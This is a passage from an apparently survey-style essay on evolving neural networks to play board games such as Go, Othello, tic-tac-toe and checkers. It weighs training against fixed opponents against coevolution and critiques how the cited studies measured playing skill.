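For comparison, Lubberts and Miikkulainen also evolved networks directly against Gnugo, a public rule-based program, and took 18 generations to produce one that could beat it. In a typical coevolution run, which didn't use Gnugo in training, the networks could beat it after 5 generations.

They then held a tournament between Gnugo, the networks from 40 generations of training against Gnugo, and the networks from the first 40 generations of coevolution. The Gnugo-trained networks stopped improving after generation 18, when they had learned to beat Gnugo and had little left to gain. The coevolved networks kept improving, and from about generation 7 on, they beat all the Gnugo-trained networks.

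Total wins in this tournament are a poor measure of general skill because half the field came from the coevolution run, so a late coevolved network could gain many of its wins by beating its own predecessors. Games between the two groups are better evidence, since neither group had trained against the other. But 40 victories in those games are not 40 independent tests, because the Gnugo-trained networks all came from the same line of evolution and were under little selection pressure to change after generation 18. A strategy that beat one would probably beat many of the others.

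Gnugo was also a weak opponent. It was apparently not designed for such small boards, and every network learned to beat it within a few generations. It won 23 games in the tournament, close to the total of 21 networks that came before generation 18 in one group (17) and before generation 5 in the other (4). Beating Gnugo therefore marks only an early stage of learning. Lubberts and Miikkulainen say the coevolved networks generally made reasonable moves, but a human could still beat them fairly easily.

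The number of generations is a rough measure of speed. Coevolution has to score two populations per generation instead of one, so the reduction in games or computing time was probably proportionally smaller than the drop from 18 generations to 5.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen also repeated coevolution with each technique switched off in turn, a test the dots-and-boxes study lacked. The full system needed an average of 7 generations to beat Gnugo. Without the hall of fame it needed 12, without shared sampling 20, and without fitness sharing 29. Every version eventually beat Gnugo, so the experiment measures how quickly the networks learned, not how good they finally became.

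Two of these averages are higher than the 18 generations that training against Gnugo took. The comparison is rough, because the 18 seems to come from a single run, but it suggests that replacing a fixed opponent with an evolving one did not by itself speed up learning. Learning was faster when the algorithm also kept the opponents varied. The dots-and-boxes results support this, since the round-robin population also trained against evolving opponents and learned very little.

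In *Evolving Neural Networks for the Capture Game*, Konidaris, Shell and Oren show that coevolution can fail badly when the networks are too small. Their networks competed with one another on a 9×9 board at the Capture Game, a version of Go in which the first capture wins. The first networks had two hidden layers of ten nodes each, and after more than a hundred generations they still played a nearly fixed sequence of moves and mostly ignored what the opponent did. Networks with 100 nodes in each hidden layer did respond to the opponent after 70 generations, though not always sensibly. A network can therefore learn a set sequence even without a fixed opponent, and coevolution can fail in other ways even when the networks are large enough.

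### Tic-tac-toe

Fogel (1993), in *Using evolutionary programing to create neural networks...*, trained tic-tac-toe networks against an expert system, a program that follows hand-written rules. Evolutionary programming makes new candidates by mutation alone, so it isn't strictly a genetic algorithm. With either method, a high score against a single rule-based player is weak evidence of general skill.

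The other early work on tic-tac-toe evolved computer programs instead of networks. In *Coevolving High-Level Representations* (1994), Angeline and Pollack describe programs built from simple operations, such as testing whether a square is open or placing a mark there. The programs trained against an "expert" that the researchers had written, not against one another. The "coevolving" in the title refers to a library of subroutines that evolved alongside the programs.

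The expert could lose only to a fork, a position in which a player has two ways to win on the next move. It also adapted slightly to each program: when the expert had no better move, it chose squares the program often used. Each program played four games against the expert and received 1 point for each legal move, another if the move blocked a win, 4 for a draw and 12 for a win.

After 200 generations with a population of 1,000, the best program had learned to make forks. In one recorded game, it created a fork with its third move and could have won with its fourth. It made a second fork instead and won with its fifth, scoring 20 points instead of 17. The delay was safe and earned extra points for legal moves and blocks, so the program was exploiting a flaw in the scoring as well as in the opponent.

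This program is hard to classify as either a general player or a specialist. A fork wins against anyone who allows it, so the program exploited the expert's one weakness with a tactic that is sound in general. But Angeline and Pollack found no subroutine that checked whether the program could win on its current turn or whether the opponent was about to win, which are the first two things a person learns about tic-tac-toe. The skill might still have been spread across the program in a form that was hard to recognise, as they note that the evolved code was difficult to analyse by normal methods. Playing it against other opponents would have been a more direct test.

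In *Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks*, Angeline and Pollack (1993) made fitness in tic-tac-toe depend on contests within the population. They report that this can provide a more robust training environment than a fitness measure independent of the population. They also argue that a researcher who knows enough about a task to write a good independent test may already have solved it, or may have a quicker method than evolution. This is true of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player is easy to write, but the objection has more force in a game like Go, where Richards and colleagues could find only a weak opponent to train against.

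### Ten fixed opponents

Networks can also be trained against a handful of programs, rather than a single program or a whole evolving population. Naveed and Cowling used ten hand-made players in *Using Coevolution and Gradient-based learning for the Virus Game*. In this game, played here on an 8×8 board, a player either grows a piece into a neighbouring square or jumps it two squares away. All enemy pieces next to the new position then change colour, and the player with more pieces at the end wins. The networks evaluated positions one ply ahead.

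Naveed and Cowling evolved their networks against a fixed set of ten opponents, although they call the method coevolution. Each network played every opponent twice, once with each colour, and got 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, so the highest possible score was 60. A run ended when some network beat all ten opponents in both games, or when the best score had not improved for ten generations.

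The experiments varied the population size and were run with and without crossover. The networks started either with random weights or with weights already trained on large numbers of board positions to imitate the hand-made players' evaluations. The best network from each of the twenty settings then entered a tournament, playing every other network once with each colour, 38 games each. Four of the twenty networks show how poorly the original score predicted tournament results.

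| Starting weights | Population | Crossover | Average best score against the ten programs | Tournament wins out of 38 | Rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 15 | No | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Random | 30 | No | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Random | 50 | Yes | 60 | 13 | 14 |
| Random | 30 | Yes | 60 | 6 | 20 |

An average of 60 over ten runs means that the best network reached a perfect score in every run. The tournament's winner and the network that came last had both beaten all ten opponents with both colours, so their fitness was equal. The network in the second row came from a setting in which the best networks beat the ten programs only when playing black, yet it finished well above two networks with perfect scores.

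The short runs help explain this. With a population of 30 and crossover, a perfect score took six generations on average. Each generation replaced two thirds of the population, so the algorithm had tried only about 130 different networks. Such a short search is unlikely to have found a strong general player. It is more likely that the ten programs shared weaknesses, and using ten opponents is better than using one only to the extent that they require different skills. The programs were also deterministic, so a perfect score required winning only twenty particular games.

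The tournament was also a limited test, because half the entrants had learned from the same ten hand-made players before evolution began and may have played alike. These ten pre-trained networks all ranked above the ten that had started from random weights. This is good evidence that the pre-training helped, but pre-training had given the networks evaluations of many individual positions, so their advantage doesn't show how much a more varied set of opponents would have helped.

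Naveed and Cowling also tried to test generality by adding ten hand-made players that had not been used in pre-training. Games against these new players counted towards fitness, so they were not truly held-out opponents. But in the larger populations, at least one pre-trained network beat all twenty players in the first generation, before selection could adapt the population to the new ones. That success came from supervised learning on the original ten players and from picking the best of 15 or more networks, not from evolution.

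## A controlled comparison in Othello: one set of players, three measures

Most of the small-board experiments tested networks against only one or two programs, and several changed other settings along with the training opponent. Szubert and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in Othello. They trained players in five ways, allowed each method the same number of games, and ranked the same players on three tests. One test used a program that two of the methods had also used as a training opponent.

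In Othello, players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap a straight line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs flip over. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins. Corners are valuable because a disc there cannot be trapped.

### A player made of lookup tables

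The players were position evaluators that looked one ply ahead. With so little search, any difference in skill comes from the evaluator.

The evaluator was an n-tuple network, which has no hidden nodes. It consists of several tuples, each a short list of board squares with its own table of weights. The table holds one weight for every pattern those squares can show. If white, empty and black count as 0, 1 and 2, four squares can show $3^4 = 81$ patterns, and the row for a pattern is

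$$v_1 + 3v_2 + 9v_3 + 27v_4.$$

For white, empty, black, black, this is 0 + 3 + 18 + 54 = 75, so the tuple returns the weight in row 75. The network adds the weights from all its tuples. It applies each tuple in all eight rotations and reflections of the board, so what it learns about one corner also holds for the other three.

Szubert and colleagues used networks of three sizes: seven tuples of four squares (567 weights), nine of five (2,187) and twelve of six (8,748). The tuples began as random winding paths across the board. Evolution could then move a tuple's squares or exchange whole tuples between parents.

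### One fixed opponent, five ways to train

The fixed opponent was a well-known heuristic with one hand-set weight per square. A corner is worth 1, each of the three squares touching it is worth −0.25, the other edge squares are worth 0.05 or 0.1, and the remaining squares are worth between 0.01 and 0.05. The program adds the weights of the squares its own discs occupy, subtracts the weights of those the other player's discs occupy, and chooses the move that gives the highest total.

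These weights never change during a game, which leads to predictable mistakes. Once a player owns a corner, its disc on the edge square next to that corner can never flip, but the heuristic still subtracts a quarter of a point for it. In games against the heuristic, both sides made a random move one time in ten so that the games would vary.

One of the five methods trained a single network by self-play with temporal-difference learning. The other four evolved populations of 50 networks. Two of these changed the weights by random mutation. The other two were hybrids that replaced weight mutation with temporal-difference learning, which each network did by playing 100 games against itself in every generation. Within each pair, one method measured fitness by 50 games against the heuristic and the other by a round-robin tournament within the population.

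Each method had 24 runs, and every run stopped after 3 million games, including self-play. In each generation, the heuristic-based methods used 2,500 games to measure fitness and the coevolved methods used 2,450. The two hybrids also played 5,000 games of self-play per generation, so they ran for about 400 generations.

### Three rankings of the same players

For the first measure, the best player from each run played 1,000 games against the heuristic, again with random moves. For the second, the 24 best players from each method formed a team, and every player met every member of the other teams. For the third, each player entered a tournament with 14 of the strongest entries from the Othello League, an online ranking of programs that look one ply ahead. The second and third measures used no random moves. The table gives the results for the largest networks.

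| Training | Against the heuristic | Against the other teams | Against League players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 65–70% | Behind both hybrids | Behind both hybrids |
| Evolution against the heuristic | About level with self-play | Won about 10% of games | Poor |
| Coevolution | Improved by only a few points | Lost to the coevolved hybrid | Poor |
| Hybrid, fitness from the heuristic | About 80%, the best | Behind the coevolved hybrid | 5–10 points behind the coevolved hybrid |
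| Hybrid, fitness from coevolution | 65–70% | The best | The best |

Self-play, plain evolution and the coevolved hybrid all scored about 65–70% against the heuristic. Against the other teams, the coevolved hybrid came first and plain evolution lost about nine games in ten. Scores against the heuristic therefore barely predict how a player will do against other opponents.

Testing against the heuristic also missed real improvement. The coevolved hybrid scored about the same against it with small networks as with large ones, but the large networks did better in games among these players. Szubert and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, because games against the heuristic did not present varied enough problems to tell the better players apart.

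None of the three measures is neutral. Two of the methods trained against the heuristic and the other three didn't, so the first column compares training scores with test scores. In the team tournament, a method can do well because the other teams are weak. The League players are the best held-out opponents of the three, since no method trained against them and different people submitted them. But they were the League's top entries, and the League ranks entries by their results against the same heuristic, so some may also have specialized in beating it. Unlike the first measure, the tournaments had no random moves, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of changing opponents.

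### What the two hybrids isolate

The study's best evidence on fixed opponents comes from comparing the two hybrids. They had the same network, self-play and ways of altering tuples, and trained for nearly the same number of generations, but their fitness came from different sources. The hybrid whose fitness came from the heuristic scored 10 to 15 points higher against the heuristic but did worse against almost every other opponent.

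The remaining difference is the number of results behind each score. A game between two members of the population counts towards the fitness of both, so each coevolved player had 98 results per generation, while a player scored on the heuristic had 50. Having fewer results makes scores noisier, which could have held back the heuristic-based hybrid in general, but it can't explain why that hybrid did better than the coevolved one against the heuristic and worse against other players.

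Both hybrids learned their weights from self-play. The heuristic only determined which networks survived and which one represented the run at the end, yet this selection alone was enough to fit the players to their opponent. The heuristic-based hybrid also beat the players trained by self-play alone, so some of what was selected, probably including better placement of the tuples, was useful against other players too.

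The two methods without self-play are much harder to compare. Plain coevolution hardly learned with the largest networks, so the fixed opponent can't be the only reason plain evolution failed against the other teams. Szubert and colleagues suspected that random mutation was too inefficient with thousands of weights. They tried mutations of several sizes, and each time the largest network did worse than the smallest. When they turned off weight mutation and let evolution move only the tuples, the larger network did better, although scores were lower overall.

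Mutation can do much better than this with a different network and more games. In *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation*, Jaśkowski (2014) evolved Othello players by mutation alone against the same heuristic. Networks that used every straight line of four squares had 1,701 weights and averaged 91%, while networks with ten randomly placed tuples of three squares had 270 weights and averaged 87%. The number of weights is therefore not the only obstacle. These runs were far longer: 100 players played 2,000 games each per generation for 5,000 generations. This comes to a billion games per run, although the paper gives the total as ten billion.

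Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, avoided the problem of size by using players with 64 weights, one per square. They kept mutation and selection the same and changed only how fitness was measured. One method scored each player against 50 opponents with random weights, newly drawn each generation. Another used coevolution. Against a large new sample of random opponents, the players trained on random opponents averaged 86.5% and the coevolved players 80.3%. When the two groups played each other, the coevolved players took 51.8% of the points.

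That lead is small, but it reverses the order, and with 120 runs per method the reversal is unlikely to come from one lucky run. It probably happened because random weights rarely produce a strong player. Out of 500,000 opponents with random weights, none scored 80% against the others. Even a constantly changing set of opponents can therefore train players mainly to beat weak ones.

### The Othello League as a measure

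The Othello League ranks each entry by 100 games against the heuristic, with one move in ten made at random. Szubert and colleagues submitted the best player from the heuristic-based hybrid, and it took first place. It scored 87.1% in their own longer test and 89.5% in the League's 100 games. The highest earlier score that Jaśkowski lists is 84.5%. But the hybrid's player did much worse against other League entries.

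The League's ranking has two problems. A score near 87% from 100 games has a standard error of about three points, so neighbouring places may be due to luck. Playing more games would fix that, but entrants could still train on the test program and rank highly with a best response to it.

The record had risen from 62% in 2007 to 87% in 2011 before Jaśkowski's best player reached 95.9% with only 288 weights. The League's rules excluded that player because of how it handled playing white, but a related player that scored 91% took the lead. Jaśkowski suspects that one-ply players can't score much higher, because with random moves even a perfect player would sometimes lose.

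He also writes that the record-breaking player is "not good in 'general'". It scored 95.8% against opponents with random weights, but he notes that other n-tuple players had exceeded 99% with much less computation, so it lost at least four times as many points as they did. The exact figure is uncertain, because a caption in the paper gives the same number as the player's score against the heuristic. A fixed opponent is a reasonable choice for comparing kinds of evaluator, which was his purpose, but it would be a mistake to read the League table as a ranking of Othello players.

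Johnson's student poster, *Evolution of Board Game Playing Agents* (2017), describes a smaller project with the same limitation. Its networks evolved for 300 generations against a fixed program of the same type, with both sides searching two plies. The final networks won an average of 77.3% of new games against that program, a result the poster describes as fairly robust. The new games confirm that the training scores were not just luck, but they can't show whether the networks had learned more than how to beat this program, because the test included no other opponent.

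### A study that favoured fixed opponents

In *Neuro-Evolution Through Augmenting Topologies Applied to Evolving Neural Networks to Play Othello*, Andersen, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their networks evolved against fixed players did better than their coevolved ones. They used NEAT, a method that evolves a network's weights and also adds nodes and connections to it.

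The fixed players were a random mover and then an alpha-beta program, which searches several moves ahead and skips lines that can't affect its choice. Moriarty and Miikkulainen had earlier used the same kinds of opponent in the same order in *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*. Andersen and colleagues wanted networks that could defeat the search program. By that measure, networks trained against the program had the same advantage that the heuristic-based hybrid had against the heuristic. Both studies can therefore be right, since training on a fixed opponent may be the better way to beat that opponent but the worse way to prepare for others.

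In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Learning Othello using Cooperative and Competitive Neuroevolution*, Jacobs (2008) tested this explanation more directly by measuring players against opponents they had not trained on. Each run lasted 2 million games, and Jacobs repeated the main experiments ten times. The networks had 40 hidden nodes, each evolved in its own subpopulation. Jacobs calls training against a fixed opponent "cooperative" and tournaments among the evolving players "competitive."

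One of the two fixed opponents moved at random. The other was a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning and on the games of world-class players, and it beat the random mover in 83% of games. This network always made the same move in the same position, so its games began with a few random moves, which gave 244 possible openings.

In the tournaments shown here, each player faced others with similar scores, and neither fixed opponent took part. Jacobs ran them with two sets of settings, each chosen for its results against a different fixed opponent.

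| Training | Wins against the random mover | Wins against the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent: random mover | 87% | 24% |
| Fixed opponent: trained network | 64% | 70% |
| Coevolution, settings chosen on the random mover | 84% | 35% |
| Coevolution, settings chosen on the trained network | 83% | 38% |

Against each fixed opponent, the players trained on it came first, the coevolved players second, and the players trained on the other fixed opponent last. This is the pattern to expect if the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement between the Othello studies. In its abstract, the thesis describes the players produced by tournaments as less skilled, but in its conclusion it describes them as less specialised.

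Training against a stronger opponent did not prevent specialisation. Players trained on the stronger network reached 70% against it, but their score against the random mover stayed at 64% throughout training. Weaver and Bossomaier's dots-and-boxes specialist had failed in much the same way. Training on the random mover carried over slightly better, raising the players' score against the stronger network from 10% to 24%, possibly because a random mover leads the game into a wider range of positions.

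A network can beat a random mover without understanding much about the game, though. When Jacobs and a fellow student, Vuurboom, trained NEAT against a random mover, the networks shrank from ten hidden nodes to two and won 92% of games. Most of the best networks took only two of the four corners into account.

Jacobs concludes that coevolved players can succeed against many types of opponent. Two opponents are too few to support that, and the settings had been tuned on both of them. The coevolved players also lost most of their games to the stronger network, whereas the players trained on it won more than half their games against either opponent. If the random mover makes up a share $a$ of all games, the two averages are equal when

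$$64a + 70(1-a) = 83a + 38(1-a),$$

which gives $a \approx 0.63$. The coevolved players have the higher average only if more than about 63% of the games are against the random mover. They did generalise better to opponents that a rival method had not trained on, but that doesn't make them better players on every reasonable weighting.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the result either. In small-board Go, the coevolved networks of Lubberts and Miikkulainen learned to beat Gnugo sooner than networks trained against it, even though that measure favoured the networks trained against Gnugo. Coevolution may have done worse in the Othello study by Andersen and colleagues because it lacked opponents as varied as those in Go, because the search program was a stronger opponent to learn from than Gnugo, or because the networks were judged on beating that search program. Testing both groups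 of Othello networks against players that neither had met would show how much of the gap came from the test.

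## What evolved networks' games show: a general idea learned from a flawed opponent

A win rate measures how well a network does against an opponent, but finding out how it plays requires studying its games. Moriarty and Miikkulainen did this in 1995 for Othello networks trained only against fixed opponents, and found the networks using an idea that strong human players also use. Their study is the strongest case that a fixed opponent can teach real strategy.

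### Positional play and mobility

Positional play in Othello means trying to occupy valuable squares. Corners matter most, followed by edges. Squares next to an empty corner are bad because a disc there can give the opponent the corner. Beginners often work this out for themselves. The heuristic that assigns one fixed weight to each square is purely positional.

A player's mobility is the number of legal moves it has. A mobility player also wants the corners, but gets them by leaving the opponent only moves that give up a corner. Since every move must trap enemy discs, a player whose discs cover the outside of the position gives the opponent many moves and has few of its own. It therefore helps to hold only a few discs, close together near the centre, for most of the game.

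This is counterintuitive because the player with the most discs wins. Moriarty and Miikkulainen cite work by Billman and Shaman, who found mobility much harder to learn than positional play. Many believe that players discovered mobility only once, in Japan, and that American players then brought it to the West. A player with even a basic understanding of mobility can beat the most sophisticated positional play.

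### From a random mover to a search program

Each network selected moves using two input nodes per square, one for its own discs and one for the opponent's, and one output node per square. The genome was a string of 5,000 integers, some of which marked where the description of a hidden node began and ended. Evolution could therefore change the number of nodes and their connections as well as the weights. Hidden nodes also kept their values from one move to the next, which gave the networks a short-term memory that the program reset after each game.

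The population had 50 networks. In each generation, the best 12 produced 24 offspring, which replaced the worst. A network's fitness was its number of wins in ten games, each starting from one of the 244 positions that can arise after four moves. Leouski and Utgoff (1996), in *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, point out that only 60 of these are distinct if rotations and reflections count as the same position. But the evolved networks had no built-in symmetry, so they had to learn each rotated or reflected version separately.

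Even against a deterministic opponent, these openings allow 244 different games per colour. The network makes about 28 moves in each, which gives roughly 6,800 scored decisions per colour, compared with six in the tic-tac-toe example. A network could not win most of these games by memorising a single line of play.

The networks first trained against an opponent that moved at random. Within 100 generations, the best networks won 97% of games by taking edges and corners, avoiding the squares next to corners and largely ignoring the middle of the board.

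The same population then trained against a program that searched three plies ahead. Its evaluation resembled the positional part of Iago, one of the first master-level Othello programs. Iago also had a complex mobility component, which Moriarty and Miikkulainen left out so that the program would have a weakness the networks could exploit. The networks did very poorly at first, but after 2,000 generations the best of them won 70% of games.

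For comparison, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved a population of networks with a fixed architecture of 40 hidden nodes in one layer. These networks also reached 97% against the random mover, though they took 1,000 generations. After 2,000 more generations against the search program, the best one won only 7% of its games. Playing a flawed opponent was therefore not enough for these networks to learn to exploit its flaw. The successful networks averaged 110 hidden nodes in several layers, so either the number of nodes or their arrangement could explain the difference.

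### Disc counts and legal moves

To find out how the networks were winning, Moriarty and Miikkulainen averaged the disc counts over ten games that a network won against the search program. The network held fewer discs than the program for most of the game. Around move 54 of 60, its count rose steeply while the program's fell. In the middle and late game, the network also had about twice as many legal moves as the program. Moriarty and Miikkulainen interpret this as mobility play.

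Part of this pattern is inevitable because only won games were chosen. A network that is far behind on discs late in a game it wins must gain many discs at the end. A low disc count is also ambiguous, because even before the networks learned to beat the search program, they had few discs against it due to worse positional play. The legal-move counts are better evidence, but a player with more choices is more likely to win, so selecting wins also tends to select games in which the network had more choices. Checking the lost games would help, because if the network had restricted the program's moves in those too, mobility would look like a consistent habit.

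A further test avoids most of these problems. Moriarty and Miikkulainen took the best network evolved against the search program and had it play the random mover. The table compares its average disc counts with those of the earlier network, which had trained only against the random mover.

| Network playing the random mover | Network's discs at move 40 | Random mover's discs at move 40 |
|---|---|---|
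| Trained only against the random mover | 25 | 20 |
| Trained further against the search program | 16 | 29 |

The random mover plays the same way in both cases and doesn't try to collect discs, so the difference comes from the networks. Using only won games hardly affects the first row, because that network won nearly all its games. The later network also kept its disc count low against the random mover, which makes it less likely that it used its memory to recognise the search program and adopted a special plan against it.

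This is evidence about the network's style, not its strength. Moriarty and Miikkulainen don't report how often the later network beat the random mover, but that figure would not have revealed much about its strategy. In *Learning Othello using Neuroevolution and Temporal Difference Learning* (Vuurboom, 2008), two simple hand-made players with different strategies did about equally well against a random mover: the positional one won 85% of games and the mobility one 87%. The random mover was also not a held-out opponent, since the population had trained against it at the start, although that was 2,000 generations earlier.

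Moriarty and Miikkulainen also played one of the networks themselves and lost 48–16. Late in the middle game, they held almost every edge square but no corners. The network moved to f2, which left them three legal moves, b2, g2 and g7. Each is diagonally next to a corner, and each let the network take one. It finished with all four corners. They were new opponents for the network, but they shared the search program's weakness of taking the edges and running short of moves. One game chosen as an illustration can't show how often the network would beat people, but it does show that the trap didn't depend on the details of the program's search.

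### A world champion studies the games

David Shaman, the 1993 world Othello champion and co-author of the research on how hard mobility is to learn, analysed transcripts of the network's games against the search program. He sorted middle-game moves into six types, from best to worst: (1) moves that every world-class player would choose; (2) moves that were good for mobility and had no obvious disadvantage; (3) moves that looked good for mobility but failed for other reasons; (4) moves that were bad for mobility but had some other legitimate justification; (5) moves that were bad for mobility and had at most a positional justification; and (6) moves that were bad and inexplicable.

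Most of the network's moves were good for mobility and had no obvious disadvantage. A few were the best available, and some were of the weaker types. Shaman concluded that the network's play was based on mobility. Shaman would have guessed that a human who played these games had some experience, had just been introduced to mobility and was "not very good yet". Such a player usually chose the right type of move but only occasionally the best one, and when at a loss fell back on positional play or made an inexplicably bad move.

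A champion can judge whether a move suits the position, which an average disc count can't show. Shaman's assessment also separates the network's general idea from how well the network applied it, while a win rate combines the two. The idea was sound and much more than a memorised trick, but the network applied it too poorly to be a strong Othello player.

The analysis is also limited because the paper doesn't report how many moves fell into each type, and four of the six types are defined in terms of mobility, so Shaman was looking for mobility from the start. A blind comparison would have been more convincing. Shaman could have sorted moves from unlabelled games played by both the positional and the mobility networks, and Moriarty and Miikkulainen could have checked whether the results differed between the two.

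A correct description of how a network plays may not describe what it has learned. In *Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Othello*, Leouski (1995) trained a network by self-play with temporal-difference learning and concluded from watching its games that it had "definitely gained some concept of mobility". A year later, Leouski and Utgoff reported that a network of the same design behaved as though it had the concept, but they couldn't find the concept in its weights. They suggested that a preference for owning discs near the centre, and not further out, might produce good mobility as a side effect.

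The same explanation could apply to the evolved networks, which also favoured the centre. Favouring the centre is useful against many opponents, but it is a cruder rule than keeping the opponent short of moves. The two rules will sometimes lead to different moves, and a network that follows only the cruder one will then choose a bad move. This might account for some of the bad moves that Shaman couldn't explain.

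In a more direct test, Leouski and Utgoff compared their network's evaluations of two positions, one in which Black could move to c1 and another in which c1 was already occupied. The network gave the first a significantly higher value, which they took as some evidence that it recognised immediate mobility. But filling the square also changes the discs on the board, so one pair of positions isn't enough to show that mobility caused the difference. To test a network that selects moves, a researcher could use positions in which the most central move differs from the one that leaves the opponent the fewest replies, and see which the network chooses.

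### The weakness in the opponent

This could also be called exploitation. Moriarty and Miikkulainen knew that mobility beats positional play, and they built an opponent that relied on positional play. The networks received no information about mobility, but the choice of opponent ensured that discovering it would help them win. However, a program written before anyone knew about mobility would have had the same weakness without being designed to have it. Moriarty and Miikkulainen suggest that neuroevolution might have exposed the weakness of positional play in the early 1970s, years before any human did, and this is at least plausible.

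These two accounts of the result are compatible. With three plies of search, the program could often detect that a move would give up a corner, but its evaluation ignored how many moves it would have left, so by the time it detected the danger, it might have no safe move. The networks exploited that flaw by keeping their own options open and restricting the program's. This is also good play against an opponent without the flaw, although it will win fewer games.

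By contrast, the opposite-corner reply in the earlier tic-tac-toe example beat one program but loses to any competent player. Networks and programs can exploit a flaw with sound moves or unsound ones. Both kinds of move earn the same reward against a fixed opponent, so whether the lesson is useful elsewhere depends on which flaw that opponent has.

Leouski argued that the quality of Moriarty and Miikkulainen's networks was proportional to the quality of their opponent. This is reasonable as a claim about playing strength, because the search program couldn't punish a mobility player's finer mistakes, and so selection did little to remove them. But the networks learned an idea that the opponent's evaluation did not contain, so an opponent's knowledge does not strictly limit what a network can learn from it.

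In preliminary experiments, Moriarty and Miikkulainen replaced the search program with Bill, which had sophisticated positional and mobility play. The networks did not find a way to beat it. Moriarty and Miikkulainen suggest that there may be no new strategy for exploiting an opponent strong in both.

A simpler explanation is that Bill may have been too strong for the networks to learn from. Leouski describes Bill as completely surpassing Iago. It used precomputed tables to recognise hundreds of thousands of patterns and had a separate evaluation function for each move from the 25th to the 48th. If the networks lost almost every game, the genetic algorithm would have had few differences in fitness to select on. The experiment also did not test the mobility network against a new opponent, because these networks had trained against Bill. A better test would restore mobility to the original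 search program, change nothing else, and measure how far the network's 70% win rate fell.

Vuurboom reports that evolved networks can beat an opponent that does consider mobility, if it is weak enough. The hand-made mobility player looked only one ply ahead and scored each position as

$$10(c_p-c_o)+\frac{m_p-m_o}{m_p+m_o},$$

where $c_p$ and $c_o$ are the numbers of corners held by the player and the opponent, and $m_p$ and $m_o$ are their numbers of legal moves. After 400 generations, networks evolved with NEAT won 77% of games against this player. Others won 70% against the hand-made positional player. Bill's overall strength is therefore a likelier reason for the earlier failure than its knowledge of mobility alone.

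The networks that beat Vuurboom's positional player had the same win rate as Moriarty and Miikkulainen's, but this doesn't mean they had learned the same strategy. Vuurboom notes that a mobility strategy can easily beat such an opponent, but gives only win rates and network sizes (about six hidden nodes) for these runs. The networks may have learned a mobility strategy or exploited some other weakness in the positional player.

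### Sound habits and a local trick in Go

The Go networks of Richards and colleagues learned some moves that are generally sound and some that worked only against Wally, such as the trick with the corner group, which lived because Wally defended the wrong stone. When Richards and colleagues studied the game transcripts, they found signs of general play.

One general idea the networks learned was to open near the centre. On a 9×9 board, 56 of the 81 points are on the outer two lines, so a random first move lands there about 69% of the time, which is usually a poor start. After a few generations, more of the networks opened near the centre, and later all the best ones did. Richards and colleagues say that good players do the same, and they considered it remarkable that this had evolved from the results of games alone.

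The opening is sound but weak evidence of general understanding. The network always moved first, so every game started from the same empty board, and a fixed preference for a central point was enough to produce the opening. The tic-tac-toe network that ignored the board also opened in the centre.

How the networks built groups is better evidence, because it involves many different positions. After a few generations, they could make one or two simple living groups along the edges or in the corners and extend them. Later they could make a greater variety. Richards and colleagues call this approach valid but not particularly strong, and say the networks didn't need to improve on it because it was enough to beat Wally.

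A group with two eyes survives against any opponent, so learning to make one is as general a lesson as mobility. But the networks also valued groups that lived only because Wally couldn't kill them. Training against a single program can teach both a sound concept and a false version of it, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

The evidence on 9×9 is also weaker than in Othello. The networks moved first without giving any compensation, which Richards and colleagues equate to a one-stone handicap in the network's favour. The comparison between ordinary and randomised Wally was on the 7×7 board, and the paper does not make clear which version the 9×9 networks trained against. Richards and colleagues report that networks coped with variations in play especially well after evolving against a randomised opponent. On 9×9, however, they give no results against any program other than Wally,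 and they assessed the transcripts themselves, without an outside expert like Shaman.

Richards and colleagues also used their handicap games to estimate the networks' strength. They calculate that the two-stone handicap on the 7×7 board might equal about ten stones on a full board, enough for a good amateur to compete with a master, and conclude that neuroevolution can produce quite powerful play. But the handicap measures only the gap between the network and Wally. A network that has learned Wally's mistakes can give it stones and still win without being that much stronger against other opponents.

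### Finding mobility without a planted weakness

Other Othello networks have learned mobility strategies by different methods. Vuurboom reports that Andersen, Stanley and Miikkulainen also claimed their NEAT networks learned a mobility strategy, though not at an expert level. Those networks had also trained against fixed players.

*Observing the evolution of neural networks learning to play the game* (2005) describes a coevolved population in which individual networks discovered positional play first and mobility later. The networks evaluated positions in a two-ply search, and the researchers tracked their progress using fixed computer players. The networks eventually outperformed players that searched further ahead. Evolution can therefore find mobility without an opponent designed to have a gap in its knowledge.

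The order of discovery was the same as in Moriarty and Miikkulainen's experiment, possibly because corners are easy to win from weak players and mobility becomes useful once opponents have learned to protect corners. In a coevolving population, networks that have learned only positional play could then be the flawed opponents against which mobility works. Moriarty and Miikkulainen expected coevolution to produce more general strategies because the opponents' strategy would keep changing, but they also saw that a weak network could look strong because it had drawn poor opponents.

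## Players evolved only against one another: successes and failures

In coevolution, a network's survival doesn't depend on the habits of any single program. But there is also no outside measure of skill, so researchers have to test coevolved players against opponents outside the population to find out whether they can play the game.

### A checkers network rated against people

*Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* describes how Chellapilla and Fogel evolved the network behind Blondie24. Each of the 15 networks in their population produced one offspring through small random changes to all its weights. They didn't use crossover, so the method was evolutionary programming. Each of the 30 networks then played one game against each of five opponents drawn at random from the group, searching four plies ahead. A win earned one point, a draw earned nothing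 and a loss cost two points. The 15 networks with the highest totals became the next parents. A generation took 150 games, about ten per network.

After 840 generations, which took six months, Chellapilla and Fogel played the best network's moves in 165 games on a gaming website, without telling their opponents that a program was choosing the moves. The program usually searched eight plies deep. Against players rated below 2000, the network won 84 games, drew 20 and lost 11. Against players rated 2000 or above, it won 10, drew 12 and lost 28, including all six games against players rated 2200 or above. Its rating averaged 2046, which put it in the expert class, one below master, and above 99.61% of the site's registered players.

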